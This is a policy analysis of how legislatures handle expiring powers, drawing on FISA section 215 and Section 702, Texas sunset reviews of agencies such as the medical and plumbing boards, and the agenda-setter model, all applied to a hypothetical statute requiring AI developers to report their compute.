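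The expiry date probably forced this outcome. A similar reform failed in 2014, when rejecting it would not have ended the powers, and passed once rejecting it meant losing them. The court ruling and another year of public debate came between the two attempts, so they may also have contributed. The ruling had not stopped the programme. According to ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority*, a law firm's analysis, the judges declined to order an immediate halt given the coming expiry.

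However, the programme was uncovered by a leak, not by the deadline. Bulk collection had survived four extensions between 2009 and 2011, and the difference in 2015 was that the public knew about it. An expiry date can give legislators a reason to act on a problem they know about, but the history of section 215 gives little reason to think that an expiry date will reveal a problem an agency has kept secret.

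### The lapse of March 2020

The new call-records power did not work well. In June 2018 the NSA announced that phone companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive, and that it was deleting three years' worth. By March 2019 newspapers were reporting that the agency might give up the programme.

Late in 2019 Congress extended the three powers to 15 March 2020. On 11 March the House passed a bill that would have ended the call-records power, barred the use of section 215 to obtain phone location data, and renewed the rest of section 215 for three years. The EFF complained that the House had allowed no committee revision or floor amendments.

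The Senate did not pass the House bill before the powers lapsed on 15 March. The next day it passed a 77-day extension instead, according to FPRI's *The FBI's FISA Process Is Broken* (2020). *House Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools* reports that House members returned briefly to Washington to vote on the coronavirus stimulus but left without voting on the extension. In May the Senate passed its own version of the House bill. On 1 June the House asked for negotiations, and the bill went no further. The Congressional Research Service still listed the powers as expired in April 2024.

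Both chambers had voted to keep the powers in some form, and the Justice Department still wanted them. The powers expired because the two chambers never passed the same text. The lapse ended the troubled call-records power, which the House had voted to drop, but also roving wiretaps and the lone wolf power, which the House bill would have kept. Section 702, a separate surveillance power aimed at foreigners abroad, has its own expiry date and stayed in force.

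The law reverted to how it stood on 25 October 2001. For new investigations, the FBI could again demand only the original four kinds of business record, and again needed specific facts about the person concerned. The court could no longer direct unnamed companies to help with a wiretap. The lone wolf power was only partly lost, because a very similar provision for foreigners involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction has never had an expiry date.

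A savings clause further limited the effect of the lapse. Since 2001, it has kept the expiring provisions in effect for investigations that began before the expiry date and for offences or possible offences that took place before it, and no extension has changed this. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reminded Congress of the clause five days before the deadline, so legislators knew that a lapse would not stop work already under way. That presumably made it easier to miss the deadline.

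Under the clause, a foreigner who engaged in international terrorism before 15 March 2020 still counts as a lone wolf when the FBI applies for an order years later, and can still be the target of a roving wiretap. An investigation of a large terrorist organisation may stay open for many years, and the FBI could presumably use section 215 in its 2020 form throughout, even for records about someone it first noticed after the lapse.

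The clause sets no final date for any of this. If the hypothetical compute statute had a similar clause, the ministry could keep questioning a developer in any inquiry it had opened before the end of 2031, but a developer that first crossed the threshold in 2032 would have no duty to report.

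## What happened each time FISA Section 702 came up for renewal?

Section 702 stayed in force when the last of the PATRIOT Act powers lapsed in March 2020. It lets American intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners they reasonably believe are outside the United States, without a court order for each person. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification with the rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what the agencies collect. If the court approves it, the government can order phone carriers, email services and cloud companies to hand over communications for up to a year. The Brookings commentary *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains that the judges do not learn who the targets are, and that a target need not be an agent of a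 foreign power.

The government estimates that it had 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on a community news site. Agencies may not target Americans, but when an American writes to a target, the message goes into the Section 702 database, and the FBI can search for that American by name without a warrant. Most of the fighting over renewal has been about these searches.

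Section 702's renewals provide a long record of how legislators handle a sunset deadline. Every renewal has set a new expiry date, and Congress has generally used renewals to amend the section, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

### 2007 to 2023

After September 2001 the Bush administration intercepted international communications without seeking approval from the surveillance court. It asked for that approval after the interception became public in 2005. In January 2007 the court let the government decide which targets had terrorist links, but in May the court insisted on making that decision itself for each target. The administration told Congress that individual orders took considerable resources and had created an "intelligence gap".

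Congress responded in August 2007 with the Protect America Act, which was to expire after 180 days. It allowed the attorney general and the director of national intelligence to authorise collection themselves for up to a year. The court reviewed only the government's procedures for keeping out purely domestic communications, and had to accept them unless the government's judgment was "clearly erroneous".

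The Protect America Act expired in February 2008, and Congress didn't pass its successor, the FISA Amendments Act, until July. The new law created Section 702, which still allowed collection without individual orders but required the government to get the FISA court's approval for its certification each year. The court could order the government to correct a deficient certification. Other sections of the law required individual court orders for targeting Americans abroad.

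The short expiry date seems to have worked fairly well, since Congress replaced a hurried law with a more careful one. But although the 2008 Act was stricter than the temporary law, it was much more permissive than the law before August 2007, under which the government needed an order for each target. By 2008 the argument was about how to supervise the broader power.

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012 and left its terms largely unchanged. When Congress renewed it again in January 2018, it required the attorney general to adopt rules, consistent with the Constitution, for searching the collected data. It also required the FBI, in investigations unrelated to national security, to get a court order before reading what it had found by searching for an American, unless the search was designed to find foreign intelligence or someone's life was at risk.

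The 2018 renewal also restricted "abouts" collection, which gathers messages that mention a target but are neither to nor from one, such as an email between two other people that contains a target's address. Congress banned this collection but let the government restart it after notifying the intelligence and judiciary committees and giving them thirty days to review the plan. In an emergency, the government could restart collection first and notify the committees within a week.

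The new limits on the FBI were not enough to prevent improper searches. In April 2022 the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 of them, according to *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a newsletter by Locke Step. The FBI had looked up people arrested during the George Floyd protests of 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

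Section 702 next came up for renewal in December 2023, when Congress put a short extension in the annual defence bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024) gives the new expiry date as 19 April 2024.

### The 2024 Act

Legislators had much better public information for this renewal than they ever had about section 215. The court's 2022 opinion was no longer secret, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had published a review of the programme in September 2023. On 20 April 2024, a day after the expiry date, Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed section 702 for two years.

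The Act placed many new limits on the FBI. An employee who wants to search Section 702 data for information about an American must write down the specific facts that justify the search and get approval from a supervisor or an attorney, except where someone's life or safety is at risk. The FBI's deputy director must approve searches for elected officials, political candidates and news organisations. The FBI may no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, unless there is a threat to life or it must preserve or disclose evidence for litigation. The Act also banned "abouts" collection without exception.

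One safeguard required the FBI to audit every search for an American within 180 days, but this requirement would itself expire after two years, or earlier if the attorney general certified that the FBI had its own auditing process.

FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. According to Brookings, the Justice Department's inspector general found in October 2025 that the FBI no longer made improper searches on the old scale, and partly credited the 2024 Act. However, the Act partly wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI already had. Brookings argues that upcoming renewals give agencies a reason to regulate themselves. If so, some of the benefit of the expiry date may have come before Congress voted.

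The figures may be too low. Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center for Justice, testified to the Senate that the FBI doesn't track all its searches.

The largest proposed restriction, a House amendment requiring a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about Americans, failed on a 212-212 tie. It made exceptions for emergencies, consent and known cyber threats. Officials had argued that the FBI usually makes such searches early in an investigation, before it has enough evidence to get a warrant, and that the requirement would force it to ignore threats in information it had lawfully collected. A federal district judge in New York later ruled that these searches do generally require a warrant, though the surveillance court has rejected that view.

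The same Act widened the programme. It added information about the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence, and it required agencies to allow searches of the data to vet any foreigner applying to travel to the United States. The executive branch had previously understood the law to forbid searches made only for vetting.

The most disputed change was to the definition of an "electronic communication service provider", which determines whom the government can compel to help. The old definition covered phone carriers, email, messaging and cloud computing services, and other communication providers with access to people's communications. The government had tried to compel one company, still unnamed, but both the surveillance court and its appeals court held that the company's service fell outside the definition.

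Congress went beyond that one kind of service and added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It exempted homes, public accommodation such as hotels, community facilities and places that serve food, which suggests that the wording would otherwise reach even those places.

On a plain reading, the new wording would cover a data centre operator even if it rents out only floor space, power and cooling and never handles a message. Such a company could argue under the old definition that it wasn't a communication provider, but the new one covers it if its staff can get to the servers. Cloud companies were already covered, so the change mainly affects businesses that house other companies' machines. The Act also added "custodian" to the list of people at a covered company whom the government can compel, which already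 included officers, employees and agents.

Lawyers quoted by Brookings warned that the broad definition would extend surveillance to places where agencies were especially likely to pick up Americans' communications by accident. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow the wording in a later bill. Congress removed his narrower wording from the final version of that year's defence bill, so the definition stayed broad.

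The 2024 renewal restricted what the FBI could do with the information, but it also expanded who had to provide it and the purposes for which agencies could collect it. Members of Congress who wanted only the FBI restrictions still had to vote on the whole Act.

### The deadlines of 2026

Section 702 was next due to expire on 20 April 2026. President Trump, who had written "KILL FISA" before the 2024 vote, now wanted an 18-month renewal without changes (Reason, *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'*, 2026). Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had voted for the warrant amendment in 2024 but said he would extend the law as it was. Other Republicans still insisted on a warrant requirement.

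| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Five-year renewal with some new limits on FBI searches | More than a dozen House Republicans block it |
| 17 April | 18-month renewal without changes | Fails in the House; about 20 Republicans join most Democrats against it |
| 17 April | Extension to 30 April | Both chambers pass it |
| 29 April | Three-year renewal with some new limits | House passes it, 235 to 191 |
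| Around 30 April | Extension of about 45 days, to 12 June | Both chambers pass it |
| 5 June | Taking up the House's three-year bill | Senate votes against, 47 to 52 |
| 11 June | Extension of three weeks | House rejects it, 198 to 218 |

The House held its first three votes in the early hours of a Friday. Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026) reports that Republican leaders had used the House's procedural rules to prevent another vote on a warrant requirement.

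The bill the House passed on 29 April would have renewed the section until April 2029. It would have required FBI attorneys, rather than supervisors, to approve searches for Americans, and deliberate misuse could have led to five years in prison. It would also have banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital dollar. According to the public radio report *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (KIOS, 2026), the Speaker added this unrelated ban to win over members of his own party, although the Senate's Republican leader had repeatedly said it could not pass there.

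By early June, the two parties seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it as long as Pulte remained Trump's choice.

On 11 June the House defeated the three-week extension, and Senate Republicans' requests to pass one by unanimous consent also failed. Both chambers then left Washington. That afternoon Trump nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as permanent director, but said Pulte would still serve "for a short while". Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June.

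The appointment was only part of the cause. According to Locke Step, Democrats voted no because of Pulte, but 19 Republicans voted no because the extension had no warrant requirement. If those 19 had voted yes, the vote would have been 217 to 199 in favor. The privacy group EPIC (2026) blames congressional leaders for pressing members to renew the section unchanged and blocking votes on reforms. Still, 42 Democrats had voted for renewal in April, and if Trump had chosen someone else, a few of them would probably have voted yes and saved a three-week extension.

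Few legislators wanted the power to end in June, so the lapse is poor evidence that they examined it and found it too broad. The lapse does show that a renewal can fail even when the government says, as it did here, that the power supplies more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing. Members who can block a renewal may also demand changes unrelated to the power itself. Democrats asked for a different intelligence director, which would not have changed the scope of the surveillance. The renewal of a compute-reporting statute could likewise depend on who runs the ministry.

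The dispute continued after the lapse. According to *Senate Democrats Aren’t Happy About Trump’s Spy Law Ultimatum* (Sledge, 2026), Senate Democrats believed they were on a "glide path" to renewal until Trump paused Clayton's nomination. Clayton appeared before the Intelligence Committee in mid-July, and the Senate's Democratic leader thought he performed so badly that he was less likely to get Democratic votes. Warner still wanted a confirmed director before any renewal, but Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone* (2026) suggests that the urgency had gone.

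### Why collection continued

Renewal had lost much of its urgency because the agencies were still collecting communications. Under the 2008 Act, any order or directive in effect when the section expires remains in effect until its own end date. The surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March 2026, about a month before the original deadline. The Brennan Center calculates that the agencies can use it until 17 March 2027.

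The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still obey directives after the lapse, and that the law still protects them from being sued for doing so. A company can challenge a directive in the surveillance court, and the government can ask the court to enforce it. Before the April deadline, some carriers had said they might stop cooperating after a lapse. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

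The surveillance court set a precedent in 2008 when it held that directives issued under the Protect America Act remained binding after the Act expired, and that it could still enforce them. The government had asked it to make a company obey one of these directives. The court's appeals court upheld the decision without discussing the effect of the Act's expiration.

In November 2026 Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702*. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies began refusing to cooperate.

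The lapse is therefore also weak evidence that Congress will accept losing the power. Section 702's savings clause has a definite end, unlike section 215's, but it delayed the practical deadline by nine months. Agencies that obtain a new certification shortly before the statute expires gain almost a full year. A compute statute would create the same opportunity if it let the ministry's annual orders to developers remain in force after the statute expired.

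When the certification expires, the government will generally have to use the original FISA procedure, which requires it to apply to the court separately for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly do this for about 350,000 people, many of whom might not qualify.

On 6 June the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They asked that the intelligence agencies identify what they would lose if Section 702 lapsed and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would probably raise the same legal questions as the surveillance programme that the Bush administration ran without court approval. The possibility of one makes the effect of a lapse less certain than the statute suggests.

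### The November push

In the November 2026 elections, the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. The next Congress would probably demand stronger warrant requirements, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), so supporters of the existing programme had a reason to hurry. The attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the director of the CIA wrote to congressional leaders asking for an immediate renewal.

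Some senior Democrats agreed with the administration about the timing. Jim Himes, who is due to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to "take the win" before January, because the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". Warner said renewal this year would have to be part of a larger bill. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, proposed using the annual defence bill, saying, "We don't have two weeks to work just on FISA."

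The lapse had in effect let supporters choose which Congress would decide. Collection was secure until March, so they could try the outgoing Congress first and then the new one if necessary. Himes promised that "we'll do something in the first quarter" if the first attempt failed.

More than two dozen civil liberties groups asked congressional leaders on 12 November to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill and any other must-pass bill. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports that they wanted an open debate and separate votes on reforms. The senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee also opposed adding it to the defence bill. Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, doubted that any renewal could pass before January.

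The public still couldn't read the court's latest ruling, issued in March, which according to EPIC identified significant compliance problems affecting Americans' constitutional rights. In April Cotton and Warner had asked the government to publish it within 15 days. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported on 24 September that the government had missed a statutory deadline for declassifying it. The ruling was still secret in mid-November, according to Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*. The public therefore had less recent evidence about the programme's problems than it had before the 2024 vote.

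As of 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the defence bill, and on 4 December *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still treated the question as open. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that the bill was in final negotiations in early December and that party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill. The House plans to sit until 17 December and the Senate until 18 December. If they adjourn without renewing Section 702, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the certification expires.

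## What did state sunset reviews abolish, keep or enlarge?

Sections 215 and 702 are only two laws, both in the unusual field of intelligence. Since 1976, American states have set expiry dates for hundreds of agencies, many of them in everyday fields such as plumbing, medicine and barbering. The states' record is a better guide to what legislators do at an ordinary renewal, when intelligence gathering isn't at stake and few voters are watching.

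### How a review works in Texas

Texas created its sunset process in 1977. State law sets the agencies' expiry dates, and a renewal usually lasts twelve years. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), 134 bodies are on the schedule and about 22 come up for review every two years. A few of them, such as river authorities, can be changed through the process but not abolished.

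The commission has five senators, five members of the House and two members of the public. It has about 30 staff, according to the Texas Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer.

The current reviews began in September 2025, when the commission posted each agency's evaluation of its own duties, performance and problems. Commission staff then study each agency, take confidential comments from people who deal with it, and publish a report. The commission holds a public hearing on the report and votes on its recommendations at a second meeting. The legislature considers a bill for each agency between January and June 2027, and legislators may drop the commission's recommendations or add their own. If the bill fails, the agency has up to a year to wind up its affairs.

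The law requires reviewers to consider whether the agency does anything that no statute authorises, and whether it could protect the public while burdening people less. For an occupational licence, they must also consider whether the licence is the least restrictive rule that would achieve its purpose. A legislature would want answers to much the same questions about a compute rule.

### Spread and retreat

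In *Sunset* (1990), Kearney counted 36 states that adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1982. Many found the reviews hard to keep up. Alabama's legislature took on more reviews than it could seriously carry out. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after finding that reviews cost far more than they brought in, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). In a 2001 survey described in the same article, 32 of the 45 states that replied had adopted a sunset process at some point, but only 16 still had one.

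Counts of states with sunset laws depend on the definition. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015), a study for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, lists only five states that had repealed their sunset laws and three that never had one. But it counts states as having sunset laws even if they only attach expiry dates to particular laws, an approach that the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* calls "clausal". An expiry date on a compute rule would also be clausal, and it would bring no commission, staff report or hearing unless the drafters provided for them.

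### How often agencies ended

Kearney surveyed the states that had adopted sunset laws in 1988 and 1989. He found some terminations but gave more weight to the many changes in what the surviving agencies did and how they worked. Most of the terminations came early. Common Cause had counted 271 by 1982, and the total had reached only 325 by January 1989. This is probably because, as Quandt suggests, the first reviews cleared out a backlog of low-value agencies and the rest learned how to survive.

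Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 reviews in eleven states, mostly from 2005 to 2014.

| State | Reviews | Boards or laws eliminated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Nevada | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Oklahoma | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Washington | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Hawaii | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware together | 48 | 0 | 0% |
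| All eleven | 505 | 104 | 21% |

Ohio reviews many small boards and temporary committees, which are easy to close. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11 percent.

Even that figure may overstate how much regulation ended. Baugus and Bose describe mergers as a separate outcome, but their counts have only two categories, eliminated and renewed, so a merged board could be in either. When Maryland abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with electric current, it set up a committee under the state nursing board to regulate them.

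The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977, with 42 agencies and programmes abolished outright and another 54 abolished with their work moved elsewhere. Outright abolitions equal about 7 percent of the number of reviews. Roughly 500 reviews presumably ended with the agency still in place, but this is a loose estimate because one review can end several programmes and some reviews could not have ended in abolition.

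A legislature can abolish an agency and keep its programs. In 2025 the Texas legislature abolished the Lottery Commission by passing no sunset bill for it, but a separate bill moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. If a legislature closed a ministry's AI office in this way and had another department collect developers' reports, developers would still have to file the same reports.

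Ending the rule itself is much rarer, at least for occupational licences. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, searched forty years of audit records and other reports and found only eight cases in which a state stopped licensing an occupation. They trace two of these to sunset reviews in Colorado, one for funeral directors and one for egg inspectors. Courts ended two others. In four of the eight cases, people soon tried to bring the licence back.

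Reviewers seldom recommended ending a licence, and when they did, legislatures usually ignored them. Hawaii's auditors recommended at least three times that the state stop licensing barbers and beauty workers, and each time the legislature kept the licences. Maryland's reviewers made the same recommendation about foresters in 1982, 1992 and 2012.

Thornton and Timmons mainly blame lobbying by the licensed occupations, which have far more at stake than any single customer. Licensing boards also tend to pay for themselves through fees, so closing one may cost the state money.

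### Narrower duties and new powers

Texas has since had more success in removing licences. In the two sessions before 2025, the sunset process ended 68 types of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 businesses and individuals, including guard dog trainers and cemetery brokers. These cuts followed a 2013 law that required reviewers to consider whether each licence was the least restrictive option. The law may have helped by giving them a specific reason to recommend ending a licence even when they wanted to keep the agency that issued it.

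One review can also narrow some parts of a law and strengthen others. After the 2018–19 review of the Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission, the state cut the number of alcohol licence and permit types from 75 to 36. The Sunset Advisory Commission says the review also strengthened the agency's ability to regulate the industry. In 2025 the legislature used a sunset bill to add a requirement that state agencies have their information security tested every two years.

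The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that interest groups use must-pass sunset bills to enlarge government. It wants to repeal the "must pass" provisions and have the commission concentrate on cutting. The criticism is notable because a group that wants smaller government might have been expected to like the process as it is. It is hard to say how often such enlargement happens, because the commission's headline totals cover abolished agencies and money saved but not added powers.

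Baugus and Bose give a rough idea of how often renewal changes a law, using 15 reports that they call a nonscientific sample. Legislatures renewed five laws with no significant change and seven with significant changes or recommendations, abolished two and deferred one decision. The changes could be a shorter list of duties, a longer one or a new board member.

### What the studies cannot measure

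Economists have tried to get around these problems by comparing whole states. Sobel and Dove (2016), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, compared review procedures across all fifty states and concluded that sunset provisions were the most effective at lowering the overall level of regulation. This is the best statistical support for the idea that expiry dates restrain rules. But a lower total doesn't show whether a particular rule kept applying to the people it was written for, and states that adopt sunsets may also regulate less for other reasons.

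A newer study by Jones and Quandt compares how economic output changed in states that adopted sunsets with how it changed in other states over the same years. *New Research*, published by the Cicero Institute, the policy group where Quandt is chief economist, describes the data set, which covers 1963 to 2022. On average, adoption was associated with a rise of about 27 percent in output per person within ten years.

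That average effect is surprising for a review procedure. Quandt reports that it becomes meaningfully smaller when the comparison leaves out poorly matched states, and that some groups of states show negative effects. Evidence on sunsets for rules, rather than agencies, comes from only four states. An earlier study that Baugus and Bose cite found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

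These studies cannot show what an agency would have done without an expiry date. A board that drops an unpopular inspection a year before its review counts as renewed unchanged, even if the deadline was the reason. The counts also give a dormant committee the same weight as a medical board. To test whether a sunset keeps a rule narrow, researchers would have to compare the law before and after each renewal, recording who it covered, what it required of them and what the state could do with the results. The studies by Kearney, Baugus and Bose, and Thornton and Timmons do not make this comparison.

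### The medical board in 2017

When a Texas agency's own bill fails, the legislature normally saves the agency with a "safety net" bill that postpones several agencies' expiry dates by two years. In 2017 five agencies needed such a bill: the Texas Medical Board and the boards for psychologists, social workers, counsellors and family therapists. The Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative House members, first blocked the bill before a deadline, which left its fate to the Senate, according to the local news outlet Community Impact (2017).

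Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, presides over the Senate. He refused to pass the sunset bill when the House would not agree to two laws he wanted, one restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use and the other on property taxes. Without the sunset bill, the agencies would have begun shutting down in September. A former director of the sunset commission told the Texas Tribune (2017) that anybody could then have called themselves a doctor.

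Governor Greg Abbott called a special session, put the sunset bills first and promised to add 19 other subjects, including the bathroom bill, once those bills had passed. The House voted unanimously to renew the agencies on 11 August (Associated Press, 2017). The bathroom bill passed the Senate but never reached a vote in the House, where the Speaker refused to send it to a committee (Texas Tribune, 2017).

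Patrick's tactic got him the special session, but the bathroom law did not pass. He got the session because nobody was willing to lose the medical board, which is also why the board's expiry date put almost no pressure on the board itself. The Texas Medical Association's *Medical Board Renewed; Special Session Ends* welcomed the renewal of the agency that regulates the association's members.

### The plumbing board in 2019

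Two years later the legislature did let the sunset date pass for one agency, the Texas State Board of Plumbing Examiners. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas State Board of Plumbing Examiners Staff Report* (November 2018) had criticised the board for its reluctance to change and recommended moving its work to the Department of Licensing and Regulation, which already oversaw electricians. A plumber could wait eight months for a licence, and the department thought it could cut the wait to weeks.

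Parts of the industry objected to losing their own board, according to the Texas Tribune's *Safety is at risk* (2019). The House voted to delay the move until 2021, but negotiators from the two chambers removed the delay. The House then rejected the final bill, 57 to 88.

Before that vote, Chris Paddie, the commission's vice chair, had told members that the safety net would preserve the board if the bill failed. The Texas Tribune's *Texas plumbing board and laws abolished after legislative strife* (2019) reports that he corrected himself three hours later, explaining that there was no safety net and that the plumbing law itself would expire. The House still refused to reconsider, by 68 to 76, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2019). Members had first voted without knowing what would happen if the bill failed, but learning this changed few votes. Some may have expected a special session to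 save the board, since governors had called them after similar failures in 2009 and 2017.

All plumbing licences would have expired on 1 September 2019. For another year, the board could have pursued violations committed before that date but not after it, so the wind-down would have worked like a savings clause with a fixed end.

On 13 June Abbott stopped the expiry by executive order, suspending the sunset clause until 31 May 2021. He used the Texas Disaster Act, which lets the governor suspend laws "prescribing the procedures for conduct of state business" if they would hinder the response to a disaster. The disaster was Hurricane Harvey, which had struck in August 2017. His reason, given in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Takes Action To Keep Texas State Board Of Plumbing Examiners* (2019), was that rebuilding and future storms required licensed plumbers. It is debatable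 whether an agency's expiry date is a "procedure", and one Republican legislator called the order a "massive expansion of executive power".

Some plumbers had planned a rally at the Capitol to demand a special session, and the Texas Tribune reported that they turned it into a "thank you rally".

In 2021 the legislature kept the board as a separate agency, against the reviewers' main recommendation. Senfronia Thompson, who had led the opposition in 2019, authored the renewal bill, *Texas House Bill HB636* (2021). The bill dropped a compulsory training course for plumbers who run a business and took away field staff's power to issue citations. But it also required fingerprints and criminal record checks for new licences, added grounds for discipline, and let the board investigate violations that nobody had reported to it.

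The bill set a new expiry date of September 2027. The Sunset Advisory Commission's page on the Texas State Board of Plumbing Examiners now lists the next review for 2032–33, so the legislature has apparently postponed the date again.

### How far a compute rule would resemble these agencies

Enforcing a compute rule would also require technical staff. Seven of the plumbing board's nine members came from the profession, and a ministry that questions AI developers would probably have to recruit from the industry it oversees too. The Texas reviewers could compare the board with another agency, but a new AI ministry may have no counterpart in its own country, which would make poor performance harder to spot.

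Some developers might also want to keep the rule, especially if it overrode stricter local laws or burdened their rivals. But they would have less reason to than plumbers do, because a reporting duty doesn't give them the right to do work that others may not, as a licence does. Texas also has roughly 60,000 licensed plumbers, with customers in every legislator's district, whereas a compute rule would cover only a few companies.

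Legislators would also have less financial reason to keep a compute statute than to keep the plumbing board. The board took in about $5.2 million in fiscal 2017 and spent about $2.6 million, according to the House Research Organization, which analyses bills for Texas legislators. Most of the surplus went to the state. Letting a compute statute lapse could save money unless the statute charged substantial fees.

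If a compute rule lapsed, developers would still be training models the next day and the public would probably notice nothing. Legislators could therefore accept its expiry more easily than the end of medical licensing. The threat of expiry is thus more credible than it was for the Texas boards, but a rule that still serves its purpose is also easier to lose. A governor or president who wanted to save the rule might try emergency powers, as Abbott did, and the Commerce Department's cloud proposal already relied on a declared national emergency.

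The Texas timetable would not suit AI, because training runs grow too fast for a twelve-year cycle. A two-year cycle would fit better, but a Texas review already takes most of two years, so reviewers would have to start again almost as soon as the legislature voted.

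## When does a renewal deadline widen powers?

When a law comes up for renewal, legislators sometimes expand the powers they were supposed to reconsider. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 let the government compel assistance from more kinds of companies, and the 2021 plumbing bill in Texas let the board open investigations without a complaint. Legislators might have made both changes without a deadline. But a deadline can itself help widen a power, according to a theory that began with school budgets.

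### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled communities where an official, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget and residents can only vote yes or no. If residents vote no, spending falls back to a level that the law has fixed in advance, sometimes zero. They assumed that the agenda setter wants to spend as much as he can. He therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback, and he can propose a larger one when the fallback is worse for residents.

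The same reasoning applies to a rule that is about to expire. Suppose the rule's scope can range from 0 (no rule) to 10 (the widest rule anyone wants), and the median legislator prefers 4. She votes for any bill at least as close to 4 as the reversion point, *r*. If *r* is below 4, she accepts any scope from *r* to 8 − *r*.

| What happens if no bill passes | Reversion point | Bills that pass | A drafter who wants 8 gets | A drafter who wants 2 gets |
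|---|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent law continues at 4 | 4 | Only 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The law lapses, but a savings clause makes this feel like 3 | 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 3 |
| The law lapses completely | 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 2 |

If the law lapses completely, the median legislator ends up four points from the rule she wants. A rule at 8 is also four points away, so she will vote for it if, as Romer and Rosenthal assume, a tie counts as a yes. A deadline therefore gives more power to whoever writes the renewal bill, and the worse a lapse looks, the more power they gain. Whether the rule widens or narrows depends on what that person wants.

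Romer and Rosenthal applied their model to sunset laws. A bill before Congress in 1976 would have required new authorisation for federal programmes at least every five years. Most critics objected to the reviewing workload, or to letting funding for programmes such as national defence fall to zero in the meantime. Romer and Rosenthal added that, for programmes most legislators want to keep, such reviews "may tend to increase the monopoly power of the agencies". They thought this most likely if committees were overloaded with reviews or distracted by a crisis, and agencies in effect wrote their own proposals. They argued that a fallback budget above zero would control important budgets better.

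### How well the assumptions hold

The table assumes that the lapse is a believable threat. Oregon's school districts offer a good test, because state law calculated each district's fallback budget from a figure set in 1916, which had little to do with what voters wanted decades later. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. Officials proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher in districts where the fallback was just too low to keep the schools open than in districts where it was just high enough. Voters knew the threat was real, since some districts had closed their schools for months after a budget failed.

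Oregon later changed the fallback so that, from 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected a budget could still spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is close to a direct test of a savings clause's effect, although the Oregon law protected a whole year's spending, while most savings clauses protect only work already begun.

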